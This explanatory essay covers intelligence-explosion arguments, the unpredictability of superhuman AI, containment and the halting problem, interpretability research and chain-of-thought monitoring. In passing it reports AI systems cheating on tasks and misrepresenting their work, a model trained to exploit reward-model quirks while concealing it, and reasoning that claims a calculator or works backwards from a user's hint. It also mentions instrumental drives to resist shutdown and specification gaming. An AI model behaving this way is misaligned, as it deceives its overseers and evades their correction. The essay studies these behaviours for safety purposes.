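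According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The rapid increase is more striking than the current level, because even if that 26% took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company's research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

Other measures give much higher numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. But people still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions. Anthropic has said that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, which is the sort of delay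 Thorstad has in mind.

If AI could replace human researchers altogether, far more research labour would be available. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours, so expert-level AI that needed the same computing power could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but AI companies currently employ only thousands of researchers.

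AI systems can do some of the research work that people still do, but not reliably. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts at finding solutions to one AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. They also cite an automated pipeline that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat laxer than at the main conference. But AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail to finish, so people have to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

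Kirgis et al. (July 2026), in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", ran a more direct test. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The original researchers then scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was good enough to publish, stuck with unpromising approaches, and responded unimaginatively when their research designs proved flawed.

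The test covered only two research problems, the judges had written the human papers, and six days is a short time for a research project. Still, the failures are what one would expect if AI is better at work that can be checked quickly than at work that needs judgement.

Contests to train small models as fast as possible show a similar difference. In one, a person's new method for adjusting the model's parameters, called Muon, cut the training time of a small language model, nanoGPT, by 21%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts deep contributions like this with an AI system's improvement to one component of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The AI's version ran over 15% faster than the best human versions, but experts said it used a similar strategy, only "executed better". *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest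 to train an image classifier, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while the newer Fable model introduced new ideas. One small contest is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI's lack of originality in research may not last.

Chan and colleagues think AI may automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. A theoretical study they cite found that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not necessarily prevent one if automation advances quickly enough elsewhere, including in hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

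### How long the growth would have to last

Thorstad's most general objection is that supporters have not produced enough evidence for the extraordinary claim that growth would keep accelerating for a long time. Many things grow explosively for a while. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

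How much this matters depends on how far past human level AI would have to go. Thorstad disputes that machines would exceed people as people exceed mice, or by a factor of hundreds or thousands. In a discussion below *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, a reader asked why the growth had to be sustained. The reply was that a short burst would produce something impressive but not a break in human history. Outperforming large groups of experts requires a smaller lead than the ones Thorstad disputes, though, and a burst that began near human level might be enough.

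Thorstad also doubts that more computing brings proportionate gains in intelligence. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures. Ord partly answers the chess example by pointing out that ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. For weather forecasts, the linear description seems fair, because people care about how many days ahead they can plan.

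### Superintelligence with or without an explosion

An explosion would mainly affect how soon superintelligence arrived. In the table above, software becomes a thousand times better in both cases, but it takes 30 years when r is 0.7 and just over three when r is 1.5. Those figures hold computing power fixed, but companies are still buying more and better chips, which raises effective compute without a feedback loop. If human researchers, with some help from AI, can also keep improving the software, AI could pass every human expert without progress ever speeding up sharply.

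Chalmers argues that even if the feedback loop slows to a stop, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Copying the AI would add to those effects.

The feedback loop matters more if ordinary progress is going to stall. Spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent rate for many years, and human researchers may find the remaining problems too hard. If AI automated its own research before then, and r was above 1 after allowing for the shortage of chips, software could keep improving on existing hardware. If automation came later, or r was too low, AI might level off above human ability in some fields and below it in others. A fast explosion would also leave people only weeks or months to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

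Even a successful intelligence explosion might not produce a machine that surpasses people in every domain. AI research is unusually well suited to AI because it is digital and many of its results are easy to measure. Ord warns that a system with unlimited effective compute might still perform no better than people at tasks with no reliable way to score the answers. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, meaning that the self-improving ability may grow without improving the others. He suggests that a system that is very good at design could build other systems with the abilities it lacks. A machine with poor taste in novels might design one with excellent taste, but it would need some way to tell when it had succeeded.

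## Why the actions of a more capable system are hard to predict

If machines surpass people, people will often be unable to predict what a machine will do next, even if its makers know exactly how they built it. This is because, as with Deep Blue, anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well, so a weaker player must get some predictions wrong.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this unpredictability to games that are too complicated to play perfectly and in which the weaker player makes predictions without help from a machine.

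### Knowing the result but not the moves

The result of a game can be nearly certain even when the moves are hard to predict. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The expected score is 0.5 for players with equal ratings and about 0.99 for a player with an 800-point lead.

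Suppose the weaker player tries to guess the stronger player's moves and gets each one right half the time, which would be a good success rate. The chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is then 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. So the weaker player can be almost sure of losing but has almost no chance of predicting the full sequence of moves that leads to the loss.

Vingean uncertainty means not knowing what a more capable agent will do but being confident that it will reach its goal. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would make the same guess for both men, which is the best move he could find himself. But he still expects Kasparov to win.

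Two players can be equally predictable move by move and still have different chances of winning. An example from Arbital is an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs.

You should forecast the game differently depending on whether you are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you gave Deep Blue's moves. Suppose that in each position you give a total of 2% to moves that would lose the game, because you can't see what is wrong with them. Deep Blue will almost never play one. RandomBlue plays one 2% of the time, so over 40 moves it has a 55% chance of playing at least one. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably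 seen something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make you expect to do better than before.

The rules of chess determine which moves win, but no human can follow all the possible games. If you could, a better player's moves would no longer be puzzling. According to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, a better player knows more truths about those possible games than you do. A surprising move from such a player is evidence of a truth you didn't know.

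In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. One commenter replied that there is nothing strange about this, because anyone can also predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on.

The commenter is right that the pattern doesn't require intelligence. But the thermostat is unpredictable only because nobody knows what the weather will be or how many people will come into the room. Anyone who knew those facts could predict when the heating will switch on. A weak chess player, however, can see the whole board and still can't predict what Deep Blue will do.

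Both examples depend on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, and that the friend can plan a route and knows the city. Deep Blue's programmers were in an even better position because they had written its goal. If nobody is sure what a machine's goal is, confidence that it will succeed is little help in predicting what will happen.

### Rich and simple problems

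This kind of uncertainty hardly arises in tic-tac-toe. There are only 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and many games end before the board is full. A person who has learned a few basic strategies can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better against them than a bright child could. The superintelligence might choose at random between two equally good moves, but its opponent could list in advance every move that doesn't lose.

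Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power would still improve on the best solution so far. Chess is rich in this sense and tic-tac-toe is not. Some very hard problems aren't rich either. If the only way to open a safe is to guess a 20-digit code, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, a superintelligence couldn't choose its guesses any better than a person could.

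The entry *rich domain* uses a stricter definition, which adds that the known workings of the domain must not let people easily rule things out. Chess confined to the board fails this test because its rules exclude a great deal. It passes in the real world, where, as *logical game* points out, a player can bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces when they aren't looking. Even tic-tac-toe is a rich domain if players are allowed to do these things.

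The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about safety. People who watch a machine play a game, trade shares or design a drug tend to consider only the moves that belong to the task. A machine that can affect anything outside the task has more options. The number of extra options depends on its abilities and its connections to the world, so an ordinary chess program remains harmless however well it plays.

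### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The proof in Yampolskiy (2019), *Unpredictability of AI*, works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
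2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

If we measure intelligence by performance, the reasoning is sound, but it shows only that some of the machine's decisions would surprise us, not which ones or how many. The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least all the ones that give the machine its advantage. Most of a superintelligent driver's decisions would be obvious, such as stopping at red lights.

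The third step also assumes that the person predicts the machine's decisions by unaided thought. Someone with a copy of the machine could give it the same input, see what it does, and make all the same decisions without becoming superintelligent.

A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle similarly objected that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but the prediction would come centuries too late to be useful. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and a person working through one position a minute would need about 380 years to cover that many.

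Running a copy is far more practical, since software is easy to duplicate. If the copy gets the same inputs and the same random numbers, it should in principle produce the same outputs. But a machine that negotiates with people will respond to what they say, and its makers can't reproduce those replies exactly in advance. A small difference early in the conversation could make the copy and the original diverge. The makers can still run the copy through thousands of imagined negotiations and count how often it lies, which gives them a statistical forecast but not an exact one.

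Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance and that people can often predict the overall result, as Deep Blue's programmers did. His proof also does not rule out setting bounds on a system's behaviour, such as Deep Blue's restriction to chess moves.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the machine. This can't be right in general, because a superintelligence would hardly surprise a child at tic-tac-toe, even though the difference between them is enormous. The richness of the problem matters at least as much.

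Yampolskiy concludes that because AI is unpredictable, people can make it safer but never completely safe. The proof alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a machine restricted to harmless actions is safe even if its users can't predict which one it will choose. The conclusion is more plausible for a machine that acts freely in the real world, where nobody can list all the harmful actions in advance.

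### Options that nobody imagined

A chess player who fails to predict a move usually knew that it was legal. In richer domains, people may fail to think of an option. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, where the novice knows that it won't knock the table over.

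An agent can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. It might be worse than they are overall but come up with something unexpected by searching among possibilities that people find hard to handle. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. This kind of unpredictability is therefore already common, and it will not necessarily grow in proportion to ability.

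A more capable system might also find a solution that people would not recognise as one even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would see at once why running cold river water over the walls could help. If they were shown a blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no idea why it should cool anything, because the machine relies on facts they don't know, such as that a gas gets hotter when it is compressed and colder when it expands.

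This differs from a brilliant chess move, which the novice could in principle check by working through the replies, because they know all the rules of chess. The owner of the house could study the blueprint for years without finding the missing fact. But they could build the machine and feel the cold air, or the adviser could teach them about gases. So strong uncontainability concerns what people can recognise in advance, and they might still understand the solution after a full explanation.

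Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital that a superintelligence would often find solutions of this sort. The first is that some domains are both complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, since people keep discovering new and surprising ways to influence one another. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits of twentieth-century technology, although their brains were much like ours, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know all the real laws of the universe.

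The historical argument is good evidence that knowledge can be surprising, but people in the twentieth century got their knowledge from centuries of experiments, and a machine might need time and laboratories to get as far ahead of us. We also know much more than people in the tenth century did about which parts of our knowledge are reliable. Chemists know the rules for how atoms combine precisely enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it, but we have no such rules for what a sufficiently persuasive speaker could talk someone into.

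### The halting problem

A different argument for unpredictability comes from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program and input.

To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure. They could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer is wrong.

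*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed and you wanted to know whether some program T stops. You could write a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something certain to cause harm. The second program would harm people if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would also tell you whether T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

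Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program, which is impossible.

The next month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but points out that engineers need to check only one particular program, which they can design to be easy to check, rather than every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system.

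Individual programs can still be very hard to predict. One example is a program that searches for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds any. For centuries, nobody could have said whether it would stop. Since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians have known that the program never will. The undecidability of the halting problem implies nothing about whether this particular program stops.

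People can determine whether a program will do something within a million steps by running a copy for that many steps, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will ever do it. If people plan to switch off or inspect a machine after a day, they may mainly need to know what it will do before then.

CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. Designers could try to prevent this, and a sensible system would mostly run programs that were likely to finish and be useful. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

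Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable, and that approximate checkers might make the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never zero. But they think methods for proving software correct work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and would be useless for a machine that takes in the state of the whole world. This difficulty is serious, and CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice. But the difficulty comes from the size of the system and the complexity of its surroundings. The halting problem applies just as much to a word processor that can run scripts, so it gives no reason to expect machines to become less predictable as they become more intelligent.

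Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends Turing's proof to every property of a program's input and output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024) disputes this claim in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether people can tell if a machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent or moral. Telling might still be impossible for some traits, but someone would have to show that for each trait separately.

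The only way to learn the exact future of some processes is to let them run, but even these can be predictable in outline. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata that are unpredictable in detail become predictable when the observer groups cells together and ignores small differences. Predicting roughly what a machine will do may therefore be easier than predicting its every step, whether or not the machine has a goal.

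### What people can still predict

People may be able to predict some of a machine's intermediate aims without knowing its final one. According to Genewein and colleagues, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 described a tendency for agents with very different goals to adopt the same subgoals. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both benefit from more energy and computing power. Both would do worse if someone switched them off, so both have some reason to prevent it.

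Arbital applies the same reasoning in reverse. If explorers found an enormous alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that something intelligent had designed it to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

These forecasts describe tendencies, such as that a machine might try to get more computing power, but not whether it would ask for it, earn the money to buy it or steal it. They also assume that the machine pursues a goal over a long period. A system that cared only about immediate results might have little use for extra resources. Researchers have also proposed designs that would make an agent indifferent to being switched off, although Genewein and colleagues say it remains unclear how to get practical guarantees from them in the largest systems. Even a system that only answered questions might not avoid the problem. If it aimed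 to make its future predictions as accurate as possible, it would have a reason to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers.

Bostrom went further in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, saying he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought people could narrow down what it would do there by asking which values its creators were likely to have, since it would have the technology to reshape the world to fit them. This is nearly the opposite of Vinge's view, because a more powerful machine would make the distant future easier to predict. But the prediction depends on the creators succeeding in giving the machine their values. If they might fail, many more futures are possible.

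A neural network's average error often falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. These curves are called scaling laws, and many are approximately power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the error by the same fraction. If that fraction were 0.9, a hundredfold increase would cut the error by 19% and a thousandfold increase by 27%. A company can therefore fit a curve to the errors of several small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before paying to train it.

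Genewein and colleagues describe such forecasts as remarkably accurate for models of the same family. But the simple laws have failed in other settings, and forecasts become very uncertain when they extend far beyond the data. We also can't tell from a forecast of average error what a model will be able to do. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will finish the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. Someone who looked only at how often the model finished the task might think a new ability had suddenly appeared, when its accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

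Even an accurate forecast of a model's success rates isn't enough to predict which action it will take on a particular occasion. Similarly, an insurance company can predict how many of its customers will crash their cars next year, but not which ones.

Firm theoretical limits give the most certain predictions. Fox is confident that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. For example, a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem.

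As with perfect chess, though, such limits seldom settle the questions people care about, because a good approximation is often enough. To show that a superintelligence could not do something practical, a theorist would need to prove that even good approximations are impossible, and Genewein and colleagues say that theory is much less useful for this. So although nobody expects a superintelligence to travel faster than light, we can't currently determine from theory whether one could make fusion power work or reverse ageing.

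## Why the makers of trained AI systems cannot fully explain them

The makers of today's language models usually can't explain how a model arrives at its answers, unlike Deep Blue's programmers, who could explain how it chose its moves. Anthropic writes of these models on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

As with the digit reader, the difficulty comes from training rather than intelligence. Some small networks learn only clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 equals 2 on a 12-hour clock. A programmer could do this in one line of code. It took several teams to find out how the networks do it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work. One team discovered that the networks arrange the numbers in a circle. Another proposed that they add two numbers by combining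 angles, much as turning the hour hand adds hours. A third argued that some of these networks use a different method.

### Why the parameters are not an explanation

Because a company's researchers have access to every parameter of their AI system, they can repeat any experiment on it exactly and change any parameter to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr to describe what researchers still don't know about trained networks. For a pocket calculator, the top level is the task, addition. The middle level is the method, adding binary digits from right to left and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, where voltages switch transistors on and off. Researchers know a trained network's bottom level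 completely, and they often know its task because they can watch it translate, for example, but they don't know the method it uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression. One equation and a starting position can replace a thousand measurements of a swinging pendulum, and someone who has the equation can predict the next swing. A list of a network's parameters doesn't summarize the network in this way. Reading out 100 billion parameters at one a second would take about 3,200 years, and the listener would have a copy of the network but no explanation of how it works. Shortening the list wouldn't be enough either, because a shorter description can be harder to understand, just as a zip file is much harder to read than the larger document inside it.

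Ordinary software is also hard to understand once a compiler has turned it into machine code. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers once compared their work to turning such code back into something a programmer could read. But a compiled program started as code that somebody wrote, with named variables and separate functions, and a network has no such original. Training favours a tidy arrangement of the network's parameters only if it lowers the error or raises the reward.

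### How one neuron can serve several concepts

A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Researchers say that it fires when this number is far from zero. If each neuron fired for one concept and each concept had one neuron, people could label the neurons and use the labels to follow the network's reasoning.

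Many neurons seem to have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, gives the most famous example, a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many of them. In a toy case, two neurons can hold three concepts:

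| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's number in the concept's row, then adds the two products. Suppose the picture shows a cat, so the two neurons have values of 1 and 0. The test for a cat gives 1, and the tests for a car and a boat both give −0.5. If the network ignores negative results, it detects only the cat.

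If a cat and a car appear together, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two tests gives only about 0.5. If all three things appear, the patterns cancel out and the network detects nothing. The method therefore works only for concepts that seldom occur together, but most pairs of concepts, such as plasmids and cricket, seldom appear in the same sentence.

Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it react to cats, cars and boats and might conclude that its responses made no sense. Real networks have thousands of neurons in each layer, so they can represent a great many overlapping patterns.

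To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network that breaks the neurons' activity into a much larger number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. People can often name a feature from the texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that used 30 million features in place of the original's neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its next word. They then grouped features with related meanings and drew a diagram of the main steps.

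The replacement only approximates the model, so a diagram is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by intervening in the original model. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram had a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

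*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, first showed that the model uses two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59.

- One route is rough. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature that means the sum is near 92.
- The other is exact but covers only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, and this one activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

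Later features combine the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95. The rough estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because anything between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

The model never carries a 1. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The diagram for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method when asked to explain itself.

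Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its explanation imitates training text in which people describe carrying the 1, while its method for adding is whatever backpropagation produced. On this account, the model didn't lie about its method, because nothing in its training had connected the explanation to the method.

The same features are also active in text where readers wouldn't expect addition. The one for 6 plus 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model changed the year to 1998. They still don't know how the model recognizes that a bibliography requires addition, which it has to do before it can add.

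The method worked on these examples, but it gave a satisfying account for just about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also takes as given the part of the network that moves information between words, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The researchers' most consistent finding was how complicated the model is, even on simple prompts.

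The work is also slow. An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand one diagram, which covers the choice of a single word or piece of a word. At that rate, a full account of a 300-word answer would take at least 300 hours.

Researchers can also find explanations that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Changing the model's answer to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than a plausible label, but Méloux and colleagues found that some tests based on intervention can also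 mislead. They want researchers to compare every explanation with explicit alternatives.

### The dispute over how tangled networks are

In late 2026, several researchers argued that networks were never as tangled as most of the field believed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread.

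InceptionV1, the image network that supplied many of the early examples, had almost no neurons in its last layer that made sense. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The designers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, and the neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect.

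Cammarata also thinks that many neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things began by detecting just one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a neuron can fire in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts the two separately. By this rough count, about 90% of the directions have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and different criteria, so they don't show how much the tools have improved. Cammarata says the 90% figure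 depends on what counts as a single job and on how many of a neuron's weaker firings are included.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a related result at Anthropic by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

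Researchers have confirmed that facts are spread out in a language model, since they usually have to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still make sense of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's workings can be described as compactly with its ordinary neurons as with the artificial features that researchers train to replace them.

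If neurons are readable, a description of one should help people predict what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's more technical companion to the essay, using descriptions written by AI agents. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also replaced a neuron's strong firings with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. So the descriptions capture most of what matters about strong firings, but far from all of it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several functions.

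They also found that switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they measured raised the model's error by only 2.9%, so only the remaining 8% seemed to need explaining. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to get through a single word.

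The two sides measure different things, and both may be right. Goodfire's evidence is mostly about whether a person can say what one neuron does, while the evidence from Gemma is about how many neurons a person would have to consider at once. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure but plans to.

### What readable neurons would explain

A company with accurate labels for every neuron in its model could put them to several uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model, and helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

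An experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe shows both the value and the limits of this. Researchers had trained a model to write responses that would score highly on the flawed scoring system used in its training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. The scoring system supposedly had several quirks, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 cases when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing the group of features for these quirks cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

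The model also recommended chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, but the same features played only a minor part in this. Most of the influence came through features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients, so an auditor searching the features' labels for anything suspicious could have missed it.

Labels for the parts don't explain how hundreds of thousands of parts work together. Someone who knew every bank employee's job title would still have to study how the employees dealt with one another to explain why the bank failed. Researchers also can't use the labels to predict what the model will do with an input unlike those they used to work out the labels. This is testingthewaters's objection, since one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone saw it.

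### What models write before they answer

Reading a model's chain of thought is a second way to find out how it reached an answer, and it needs no special tools. The chain of thought is also part of the computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it produces the next word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this gives people an unusual opportunity, because getting models to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into human language.

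A model's written reasoning explains its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal steps. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the two matched. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It couldn't work out that cosine, and in one version of the problem it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

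In another version, the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written working changed to match. Including the user's answer had no effect on the square root, which the model got right every time.

The researchers chose those few examples because they suspected what they would find. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a broader test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

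These rates are low, but a model can follow a hint without writing anything, so the test focuses on cases where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. A model that needs its notes to solve a long problem has less opportunity to leave out the important steps. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested frontier models in a wider range of situations and found that longer chains of thought usually give an observer more information, and that the models' reasoning was generally but not perfectly informative.

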